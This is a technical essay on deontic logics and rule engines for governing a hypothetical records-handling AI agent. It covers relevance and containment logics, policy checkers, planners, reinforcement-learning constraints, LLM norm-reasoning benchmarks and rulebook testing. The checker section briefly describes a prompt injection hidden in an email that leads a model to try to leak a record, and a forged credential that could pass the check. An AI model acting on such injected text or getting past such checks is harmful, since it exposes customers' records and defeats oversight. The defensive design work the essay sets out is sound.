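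Conflicting orders also cause less harm in a relevance logic. Lou Goble, who proposed relevant deontic logics in 1999, dropped D to allow conflicts. Standefer replies that this is unnecessary, because in a relevance logic Ob and O¬b do not yield Od even with D. They do yield ¬Ob, so an engine with D would answer yes both when an operator asks whether the notice is obligatory and when she asks whether it is not obligatory. The engine still needs a check that refers such pairs to a person. After an irreversible leak, "ought implies can" similarly adds ¬Ok without removing Ok. Standefer observes that this does not excuse the agent from the original duty, which suits an auditor.

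A simple implementation can undo the benefit of weakening the rules. Russell's deontic models use one set of ideal worlds for the whole model. Standefer shows that if relevant models do the same, Ob is true at every point or at none, so Ob ∧ ¬Ob implies every sentence. With D, two clashing orders would again produce every duty. To prevent this, the programmer has to let the set of ideal points vary from point to point.

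### The Ackermann property

Relevance logicians also have a condition that resembles Hume's law. Named after the German logician Wilhelm Ackermann, it originally said that a sentence without an arrow never implies a sentence of the form B → C. The version for O is:

- If A contains no O, then A → OB is not a theorem.

Mally's 1926 system equated what ought to be with what is, so every fact yielded a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic* lists changing the underlying non-deontic logic as one possible repair.

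In Standefer's minimal system over R, no purely factual sentence A implies a duty OB. Suppose a model has a point where A is true. We can add one point where no sentence is true and another where every sentence is true, and make both ideal relative to each original point. The facts at the original points stay the same, but no duty holds at any of them, because nothing is true at one of their ideal points. So A does not imply OB. This works even if A is a contradiction, since relevant models have points where contradictions hold. In SDL, by contrast, every A implies O(f ∨ ¬f), because O(f ∨ ¬f) is a theorem.

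The theorem f → (f ∨ O¬k) does not violate the property, because the property concerns only right-hand sides that are themselves duties, and f ∨ O¬k is a disjunction with a duty as one part. In the model just described, f ∨ O¬k is true wherever f is, while O¬k is false. The property also allows ¬◇k → ¬Ok, the contrapositive of "ought implies can", because ¬Ok is the denial of a duty. The property excludes the other two bridge principles the designer might add, □p → Op and p → Op.

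Standefer cites Weiss's *A relevant framework for barriers to entailment* (2025) and Russell's 2023 book for further discussion of "ought implies can". For the records agent, the property keeps plain duties from following from facts, and the loss of disjunctive syllogism keeps the mixed sentences that do follow from yielding duties later.

### Containment logics

The other way to break Prior's argument is to reject its first step. In 1933 William Parry introduced a logic of "analytic implication", in which the conclusion cannot introduce anything new. He gave the example of a system of geometry that asserts that two points determine a line. Classical logic adds the theorem that either two points determine a line or the moon is made of green cheese, although the system may be unable to define "moon". According to *Generalized Epstein semantics for Parry systems* (2024), Parry's system was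 the starting point for a family of containment logics.

Bonzio and Pra Baldi (2018), in *Containment logics*, study a general recipe that turns a logic into one of this family. Applied to classical logic, it gives Bochvar's three-valued logic, in which a conclusion follows from some premises in either of two cases:

- It follows classically, and each of its letters occurs in the premises.
- The premises are inconsistent.

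The third truth value is infectious, meaning that a compound sentence has it whenever one of its parts does. Logicians have used it to model computer programs affected by errors and arguments that go off topic. If the log is full, f is true, but if k has the third value, then f ∨ k has it too. The inference from f to f ∨ k therefore fails, because its premise is true and its conclusion isn't.

Applying the same recipe to SDL blocks the step from f to f ∨ O¬k, since k does not occur in f. It also blocks the De Morgan detour, because ¬(¬f ∧ ¬O¬k) contains k. Disjunctive syllogism remains valid, since every letter in its conclusion occurs in its premises. The agent can therefore act on the officer's report, which relevance logic prevents. But under the second case, contradictory sensor readings still entail every duty, so a containment logic built on classical logic does not help there.

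Bonzio and Pra Baldi also apply the recipe to the Logic of Paradox, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. The result is a four-valued logic already known from Harry Deutsch's work. In this logic, conflicting sensor readings do not let the agent infer every conclusion, but disjunctive syllogism again fails, so the agent still cannot use the officer's report.

A test that only rejects conclusions with new letters misses some new duties. From the fact k, "the record is inside", the agent can still infer k ∨ O¬k, "the record is inside or it ought to be outside", which adds the operator O but no new letter. If the engine saves this disjunction and the record later leaks, the engine can combine the disjunction with ¬k to derive O¬k, and the leak then looks like compliance.

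One repair is to treat k as having different content inside the scope of O than outside it. *Generalized Epstein semantics for Parry systems* describes models by Kit Fine that order topics at each world. With such models, a designer could give Ok a topic that k lacks, and the inference from k to k ∨ O¬k would then fail.

The repair works only while the engine reasons from facts alone, but its premises normally include the rulebook, which contains Ok. The formula f ∨ O¬k introduces no letter or topic that is missing from f and Ok, so it follows from them, although the proof never uses Ok. The engine could test each conclusion against only the premises its proof needed, but it would then have to record those premises. With that record, it could withdraw the conclusion when f changes and would no longer need the containment test.

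### Disjunction introduction between facts only

A less drastic rule would allow "A or B" to follow from A only if both A and B are factual sentences. The agent could still infer "the log is full or the disk is damaged" from "the log is full", but it could not use the rule to infer f ∨ O¬k from f. Other parts of the system would also have to change, because the De Morgan detour derives f ∨ O¬k without this rule.

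*Restricted Rules of Inference and Paraconsistency* (2020) distinguishes two ways to apply a restriction of this kind. A logician can restrict every rule, or leave the rules alone and test only the overall step from premises to conclusion. The paper's own restriction concerns letters and runs the other way from Parry's, so that "p and q" does not yield p, but the same choice arises for sorts. A test on the whole inference might allow only factual conclusions from purely factual premises. This blocks the detour from f, but the test no longer applies once any company rule is added to the premises. Restricting each rule avoids this weakness, but the designer must then also forbid proofs by contradiction that end in mixed sentences.

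Under the stricter version, the agent can no longer make some ordinary inferences. Suppose the company adds a rule that if the log is full or a report is due, the agent must stop taking new work. With s for "the agent stops taking new work", the rule is (f ∨ Om) → Os. When the log fills up, the agent has f but cannot infer f ∨ Om, so it keeps taking new work. The designer can instead write two rules, f → Os and Om → Os, but such splitting increases the number of rules.

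The restriction also blocks some reasoning by cases. Suppose the agent knows that the recipient was either a partner (r) or an outsider (o), and that disclosure to an outsider requires a notice (o → Ob). It should be able to conclude r ∨ Ob. The usual proof takes each case in turn, but the first case requires the step from r to r ∨ Ob, which the restriction forbids. The agent could therefore accept r ∨ Ob from the officer's report but could not derive it for itself.

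The restriction also fails to prevent the accident that motivated it. On Monday the agent infers f ∨ ¬k, "the log is full or the record has left the company", from f. The restriction allows this because it only bars mixing facts with duties, and both parts are factual. On Tuesday an administrator empties the log. The engine replaces f with ¬f but keeps the disjunction, and disjunctive syllogism gives ¬k. If nobody has checked where the record is, nothing contradicts this conclusion. The notice rule then yields Ob, and the customer receives a notice about a leak that never happened.

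Containment logics can also fail to trigger a rule, depending on how the engine stores its rules. If the rule (f ∨ Om) → Os is among the premises, m already occurs in them, so f yields Os. An input/output engine, however, compares each condition with the facts alone. Suppose it has the pair (f ∨ q, s), where q stands for "the month has ended", and f is the only fact. Under a containment logic, f ∨ q does not follow from f because q does not occur in f, so the pair does not apply.

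| | Does f yield f ∨ O¬k? | Do r ∨ Ob and ¬r yield Ob? | Do f and ¬f yield O¬k? | Does f trigger (f ∨ Om) → Os? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance logic R with O | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Containment version of SDL | Not from f alone, but yes with Ok added | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disjunction introduction for facts only, with the detours closed | No | Yes | Not directly, but every rule with a factual condition applies | No |

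### Proof search and tools

Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1984 that the relevance logic R is undecidable, so no program can determine for every formula whether it is a theorem. Standefer's minimal deontic logic over R is also undecidable, because it proves nothing new about sentences without O. SDL, by contrast, is decidable. A designer who prefers relevance logic should therefore consider weaker systems, or restrict the facts and rules to a simple form.

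Standefer uses MaGIC, a program by John Slaney, to find countermodels showing that certain formulas are not theorems. Such a search can show that an unwanted duty doesn't follow from a rulebook, but if it finds no countermodel, the duty may or may not follow. One of Standefer's stronger systems gives each point its own set of ideal points. Nobody has yet found a complete list of axioms for it, and the usual methods of proving completeness do not seem to work, so a designer has a class of models but no proof system to implement. Adding a further condition on the models produces a stronger logic with complete axioms, including the principle that if "A or B" is obligatory, then A is obligatory or B is permitted. A conditional obligation operator, which the records agent would need to rank its duties after a leak, remains future work.

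Containment is much easier to add to an existing program. For Bochvar's logic, the engine first checks whether every letter of the conclusion occurs in the premises. If so, it uses a SAT solver to check whether the conclusion follows classically. If any letter is missing, it uses the solver to check whether the premises are inconsistent. Either check takes one call to the solver. Bonzio and Pra Baldi give a method for turning a logic's axioms into axioms for its containment version, and the method works for most familiar logics.

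Rule engines can limit disjunction introduction with less computation. Gupta and colleagues require deontic rules in Horn form, where each rule has a list of conditions and a single conclusion. A program in this form never concludes f ∨ O¬k, because no rule has a disjunction as its conclusion. It can still handle the order to stop work, with one rule for a full log and another for a report that is due. Since it never stores a disjunction, neither f ∨ Od nor f ∨ ¬k carries over from Monday to Tuesday. It cannot store the officer's report either, so an agent that has to act on such reports needs a full prover for them, working from dated facts.

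## Running the rules in an AI agent and checking the result

A rulebook affects what the records agent does only if some program applies it. That program can check each action just before the agent takes it, help a planner choose between actions, or shape the agent's behaviour during training. Researchers have built all three kinds, and the results show errors that no choice of axioms would prevent.

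### A checker between the agent and its tools

AgenticRei, the prototype that Joshi and colleagues built to govern language-model agents, handles an action in three steps:

1. A program intercepts the agent's call to a tool, or its message to another agent, and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource, such as "records agent, send, record 17". It discards credentials from issuers that the policy does not trust.
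2. The policy engine looks for matching rules and returns permit, prohibit or default-deny. A crash, a timeout or a missing rule also results in default-deny.
3. If the verdict is permit, the action goes ahead, and the program adds the text of any resulting duty to the tool's reply. Otherwise the agent receives a message about the violation.

The language model has no part in the verdict, so even if an instruction hidden in an email tricked the model into trying to send a record out, the checker would block the attempt. In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took under 10 milliseconds. The rule lookup took under 1 millisecond of that, because the engine works out the consequences of its rules when it loads them.

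Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions because the checker can stop a forbidden action but cannot make the model perform a required one. AgenticRei registers each duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the deadline passes. Joshi and colleagues suggest a signed receipt from the recipient as proof that the agent has done its duty, but they leave open what should count. For breach notices, the designer could have an ordinary program send the notice as soon as the engine registers the duty. The engine runs only when an agent acts, so the designer has to send it reports of leaks that somebody else caused.

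Two other limits affect the records agent. The prototype matches the name of a credential's issuer without verifying a signature, so a forged court order could pass. Its log includes the matching rule but omits some facts about the request, which an auditor also needs to tell whether a conclusion states a real duty.

### Rules inside a planner

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applies defeasible deontic logic to the predicted results of a robot's actions. This logic ranks rules to handle exceptions. In the simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits until the cube has visited a yellow cell, which turns a sign green and lifts the ban. For each possible push, a learned model predicts the result, and small programs called probes read the cube's position from the prediction.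 The Legislated Planner discards any push that would put the cube somewhere illegal.

The agent obeyed the law in 64.7 per cent of 400 runs, 5.9 times as often as a version that ignored the law. The rules also affected its choices as intended. When it could enter the centre, it did so 7.4 per cent of the time under the ban and 53.5 per cent with permission. Reaching a legal verdict took 16.6 milliseconds on average, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan each push.

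Most of the violations came from false facts. With exact positions instead of the probes' readings, the same rules and planner achieved 93 per cent. The average error in position was about a quarter of a cell, and the largest one per cent of errors exceeded a whole cell. Errors also led the engine to impose duties that the robot did not have. One rule says that if the cube is in the centre, the robot must move it out. The engine imposed this duty 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was somewhere else.

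Treating the cube as four centimetres larger on each side raised compliance to 88.7 per cent. This safety margin works for a prohibition because it makes the agent keep its distance. It would work less well for the records agent's notice rule, because treating every possible leak as a leak would send customers false alarms.

The ban on the centre cell is also ambiguous, because it could apply to the cube's midpoint or to the whole cube. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs and found that the midpoint stayed out of the centre in 94.8 per cent of them, but the whole cube did so in only 65.5 per cent. The keep-in rule is ambiguous too, because a file on a contractor's laptop may or may not count as inside the company. The designer should record, alongside the rule, how to measure k.

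When the sign is red, one rule requires the cube to be in the centre and another forbids it, with no ranking between them. A third rule makes the robot stop when being in the centre and staying out are both permitted. The records agent could use a similar rule to stop and ask a person when the legal department and the police disagree about a notice. But the designer must make the rule apply only when two orders clash, because if "permitted" just meant "not forbidden", every optional action would trigger it.

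In a second experiment, a new rule took effect partway through each run and revoked the permission to be in the centre. The cube was there in 152 of the 400 runs and had permission in 112 of them. Under the duty to leave, it was out by the next step in 114 of the 152. An audit log therefore needs dates for rules as well as facts, or an auditor may blame an agent for an act that was lawful at the time.

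### Norms as constraints in training

A reinforcement learning agent learns a policy, which specifies an action for every state, by trying to maximize its reward. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) use the reward for the task and express the norm as a separate constraint. A typical constraint is that the agent must have at least a 0.85 probability of reaching its goal without first entering a hazard. The constraint comes from a probabilistic STIT logic, in which an agent ought to bring about whatever results from choosing the action with the highest expected value.

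Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that meets the constraint.
2. In each state, calculate the probability of meeting the constraint if the agent takes a different action once and then follows its current policy.
3. Keep the actions whose probability reaches the threshold, and switch to the one with the highest expected reward if this is an improvement.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

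Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the final policy meets the constraint and that no single permitted change would improve it. The proof has a gap, because step 2 tests a new action used once, whereas step 3 makes the agent use it every time it returns to that state. Suppose the records agent owes a breach notice. It can send the notice or do other work, which earns more reward but leaves the notice owed. Doing other work once passes the test, since the agent would send the notice immediately afterwards. But once step 3 adopts this change, the agent does other work every time and never sends the notice. To fix this, the algorithm should recalculate the probability for the whole changed policy before accepting it.

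The experiments used two very small problems, with four and six states. In the smaller one, the algorithm found the best permitted policy for both constraints that Makarova and Abbas tried. In the larger one, it settled on an inferior policy both times. Adding random exploration helped, but for the harder constraint the algorithm found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs. The reported runtimes were all under 0.2 seconds.

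This method requires a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which nobody has for a language-model agent working with email and databases. It also allows a fixed rate of failure, and the designer must repeat the optimisation whenever the company amends a rule. A checker on the agent's tool calls is the better choice for the records agent.

### How well language models reason about norms

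A company could avoid writing formulas by giving a language model the English rules and asking it for verdicts. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of reasoning in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4, using 11 patterns of deontic inference and 8 of syllogism. GPT-4o scored highest overall when the prompt included a solved example of each pattern, with 97 per cent on the deontic patterns and 92 per cent on the syllogisms. Without examples it scored 84 and 78 per cent. Its accuracy varied widely between deontic patterns.

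| Inference | Expected answer | GPT-4o without examples | GPT-4o with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory, so permitted | Valid | 57% | 82% |
| Not permitted, so not obligatory | Valid | 100% | 100% |
| Not permitted, so obligatory not to | Valid | 72% | 90% |
| Must do A, so must do A or B (Ross) | Invalid | 40% | 100% |

The first two inferences are logically equivalent, so a consistent reasoner would accept both or neither. Part of the difference comes from the wording of the questions. Some express permission as "you can choose to", and GPT-4o refused to conclude that someone with a duty to look after their health can choose whether to do so. Many people would refuse too. The low score on Ross's inference partly reflects how Ozeki and colleagues marked it, since accepting the inference is correct in SDL. The prompt with examples included the letter that one must mail or burn, so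 GPT-4o may have got its perfect score by copying a pattern.

Without examples, GPT-4o scored 94 per cent on deontic problems that fitted common sense but 72 per cent on those that contradicted it. This gap is worrying for company rules, which exist partly to impose requirements that nobody would guess.

Words such as "must" can also lead a model to find an obligation where there is none. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether models classified sentences as obligations with and without "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". GPT-4o classified everyday statements that impose no duty as obligations 2 per cent of the time without such a word and 98 per cent of the time with one. The effect also appeared in GPT-4o-mini and in models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. People respond to these words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 to 5, adding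 one raised people's average rating of everyday statements from 1.9 to 3.3, and GPT-4o's from 0.1 to 4.9.

The effect persisted when Park and colleagues asked whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases". This weakens the objection that the models answered correctly because a sentence containing "must" is deontic in form. GPT-4o also made the opposite error, which is just as serious for a rulebook. It recognised only 6 per cent of the sentences that described duties without words such as "must". Prompts that combined solved examples with explanations reduced the bias.

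Developers have since released much stronger models than those in both studies, so the percentages are out of date, but models still make errors on newer, harder tests. *DeonticBench* (2026) has 6,232 tasks in which a model must apply written rules to the facts of a case. All eleven models tested struggled on its hardest parts, and more reasoning effort did not consistently help. In *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), models could look up the relevant statutes as they worked. This improved the best results on those hard parts, but weaker models often did worse on numerical tasks while using far more text.

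*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models can identify which cases someone must inspect to find a breach of a rule. For the rule "If it is sunny, the guard must unlock the door," those cases are the sunny day and the guard who leaves. Among nine open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and two Qwen3 models got this right, while Llama 3.3 70B chose the sunny day and the guard who unlocks the door. An auditor who made that mistake would check the notices that the agent sent and miss the leaks for which it sent none. The example shows a type of error but not how often it occurs.

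### Translating English rules into logic

Even if an engine gives every verdict, someone still has to translate the company's rules from English into formulas. In September 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called CODORD to automate this translation. According to ExecutiveGov, the programme is meant to make it faster and cheaper to translate obligations, permissions and prohibitions into a logical programming language, so that AI systems can comply with orders, laws and contracts.

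The benchmarks suggest mistakes to check for in an automatic translation. A model may turn the advice "you should save a draft first" into a duty, or omit the duty in "breach notices go out within a day". It may translate "the agent may delete or archive" as P(d ∨ a), which in SDL doesn't imply that the agent may choose either one. It may also put O in the wrong place in the conditional rules about leaks, where the four possible translations have different consequences.

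A solver catches only some of these mistakes. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines several language-model agents with a solver that checks legal reasoning against statutes. A solver can prove that a verdict follows from the formulas, but not that the formulas mean what the statute means, so it may miss a mistranslated rule that is consistent with all the others.

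In a safer procedure, a model drafts each formula and a fixed template turns it back into English. Someone who has not seen the draft then writes the right verdict for a few concrete cases, such as a leak, a court order and a closed record under a legal hold. If the engine's verdicts differ from these, either the translation is wrong or the people who wrote the rule disagree about what it means.

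### Running the test list in a theorem prover

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method for experimenting with deontic logics using existing theorem provers. The designer defines the chosen logic inside higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as objects. Each sentence becomes a property of worlds, and for SDL the designer defines O by its usual condition about acceptable worlds. The designer then writes the company's rules with O and adds test cases. Because the logic, the rules and the cases are separate layers, the designer can replace SDL with another logic and rerun the same cases.

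Isabelle/HOL, one of the programs that Benzmüller and colleagues use, searches for proofs and includes Nitpick, which searches for countermodels. The records agent's tests need three kinds of result:

- If an inference must hold, such as Ob after a leak, the test passes when the prover finds a proof.
- If an inference must fail, such as the one from Om to O(m ∨ d), the test passes when Nitpick finds a countermodel.
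- If the rules and facts must be consistent, the test passes when Nitpick finds a model of them.

Sometimes the tools find neither a proof nor a countermodel, because no program can settle every question in higher-order logic. The designer should count that test as unresolved. Starting with SDL also helps, because its results on the list are already known. If the encoded version of SDL doesn't derive O(m ∨ d) from Om, the encoding has a mistake.

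A particularly easy mistake is to encode a fact such as k as true at every world instead of at the actual world. Then k is true at every acceptable world, and the prover derives Ok from the fact alone.

### Removing every norm

The designer also tests whether the engine itself produces duties. The designer deletes all the company's rules and permissions, leaves the axioms, definitions and code unchanged, and gives the engine every consistent combination of facts in turn. The records agent has seven letters (k, b, m, d, a, c and f), so there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations. For each combination, the designer asks whether Oq, O¬q, ¬Oq or ¬O¬q follows, with q standing for each letter in turn. That is 7 × 4 = 28 queries per combination, or 128 × 28 = 3,584 in all.

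In SDL without bridge principles, the engine should return "no" for every query. It may still derive f ∨ O¬k from f, but this is harmless here and not among the queries. To detect "ought implies can", the designer also needs facts about what is possible or unavoidable, such as ¬◇k and □m.

| Result with no norms | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| ¬k yields Ob | Somebody has built the notice rule into the axioms or code |
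| k yields Ok | The encoding makes facts true at every world, or the logic contains p → Op |
| ¬◇k yields ¬Ok | The logic contains "ought implies can" |
| □m yields Om | The logic contains □p → Op |
| The engine permits every action | The engine allows whatever no rule forbids |

The expected answers differ for other engines. Input/output logic without throughput should produce only tautologies, and a default-deny checker should refuse every action. A ranking logic will still yield O(¬k|¬k), because O(A|A) is one of its principles. The designer should therefore exclude queries whose answer is already part of the condition.

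The test cannot find a hidden rule that needs a duty to trigger it. Suppose the code contains Ok → Ob. With no norms there is no Ok, so Ob never appears. The designer should therefore restore the company's norms one at a time. With only the keep-in rule in force, the engine should derive Ok but not Ob.

### Stale and contradictory facts

An engine that passes tests with fixed facts may fail when the facts change. To check for this, the designer can run one copy of the engine through a series of updates and start another with the current dated facts and rules. Both should produce the same duties. They won't if, for example, the first copy saved ¬f → Od while the log was full. Once the log has room, that copy will report Od, but the new one won't.

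The comparison misses errors that both copies share. For instance, if the notice rule covers only current leaks, both copies will drop the duty to send a notice once the agent recovers the record. Somebody therefore has to write down the expected duties for such cases in advance.

Next, the designer gives the engine f and ¬f together. An alert about the contradiction is welcome, but the engine should not add any duty about records or drop the duty to keep them inside. The designer should run this test both with and without norms, because an input/output engine that passes without norms can still fail when contradictory facts trigger all its norms.

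The Legislated Planner's false duties are a reason to test with plausible errors as well as contradictions. If a leak detector raises a false alarm in one of every thousand checks and runs 10,000 checks a day, the agent will acquire about ten duties a day to announce leaks that never happened. The company may decide to have a person confirm each leak before the agent sends a notice.

### Actions that no rule mentions

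Finally, the designer lists every tool the agent can use, including those for editing records and changing who can read a folder, and asks the engine for a verdict on each. A person needs to review any verdict that comes from the default. Under default-deny, the reviewer looks for routine and emergency actions that the engine would refuse.

Such a gap is easy to miss, as Joshi and colleagues' published policy for a payments agent shows. The policy forbids large payments without a treasury officer's approval and permits payments that have that approval. As printed, it doesn't permit small payments without approval, so under its default-deny setting the engine would refuse them unless another policy allowed them. If an officer approved a small payment, the agent would have a duty to file a report meant for large ones.

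The review should also include short sequences of actions, because a checker that judges each action separately can permit two steps that together cause a leak. For example, the records agent might copy a file into a shared folder and then make the folder public. If the agent has 20 tools, there are 400 ordered pairs, and a program can pick out those that end with a record outside the company.
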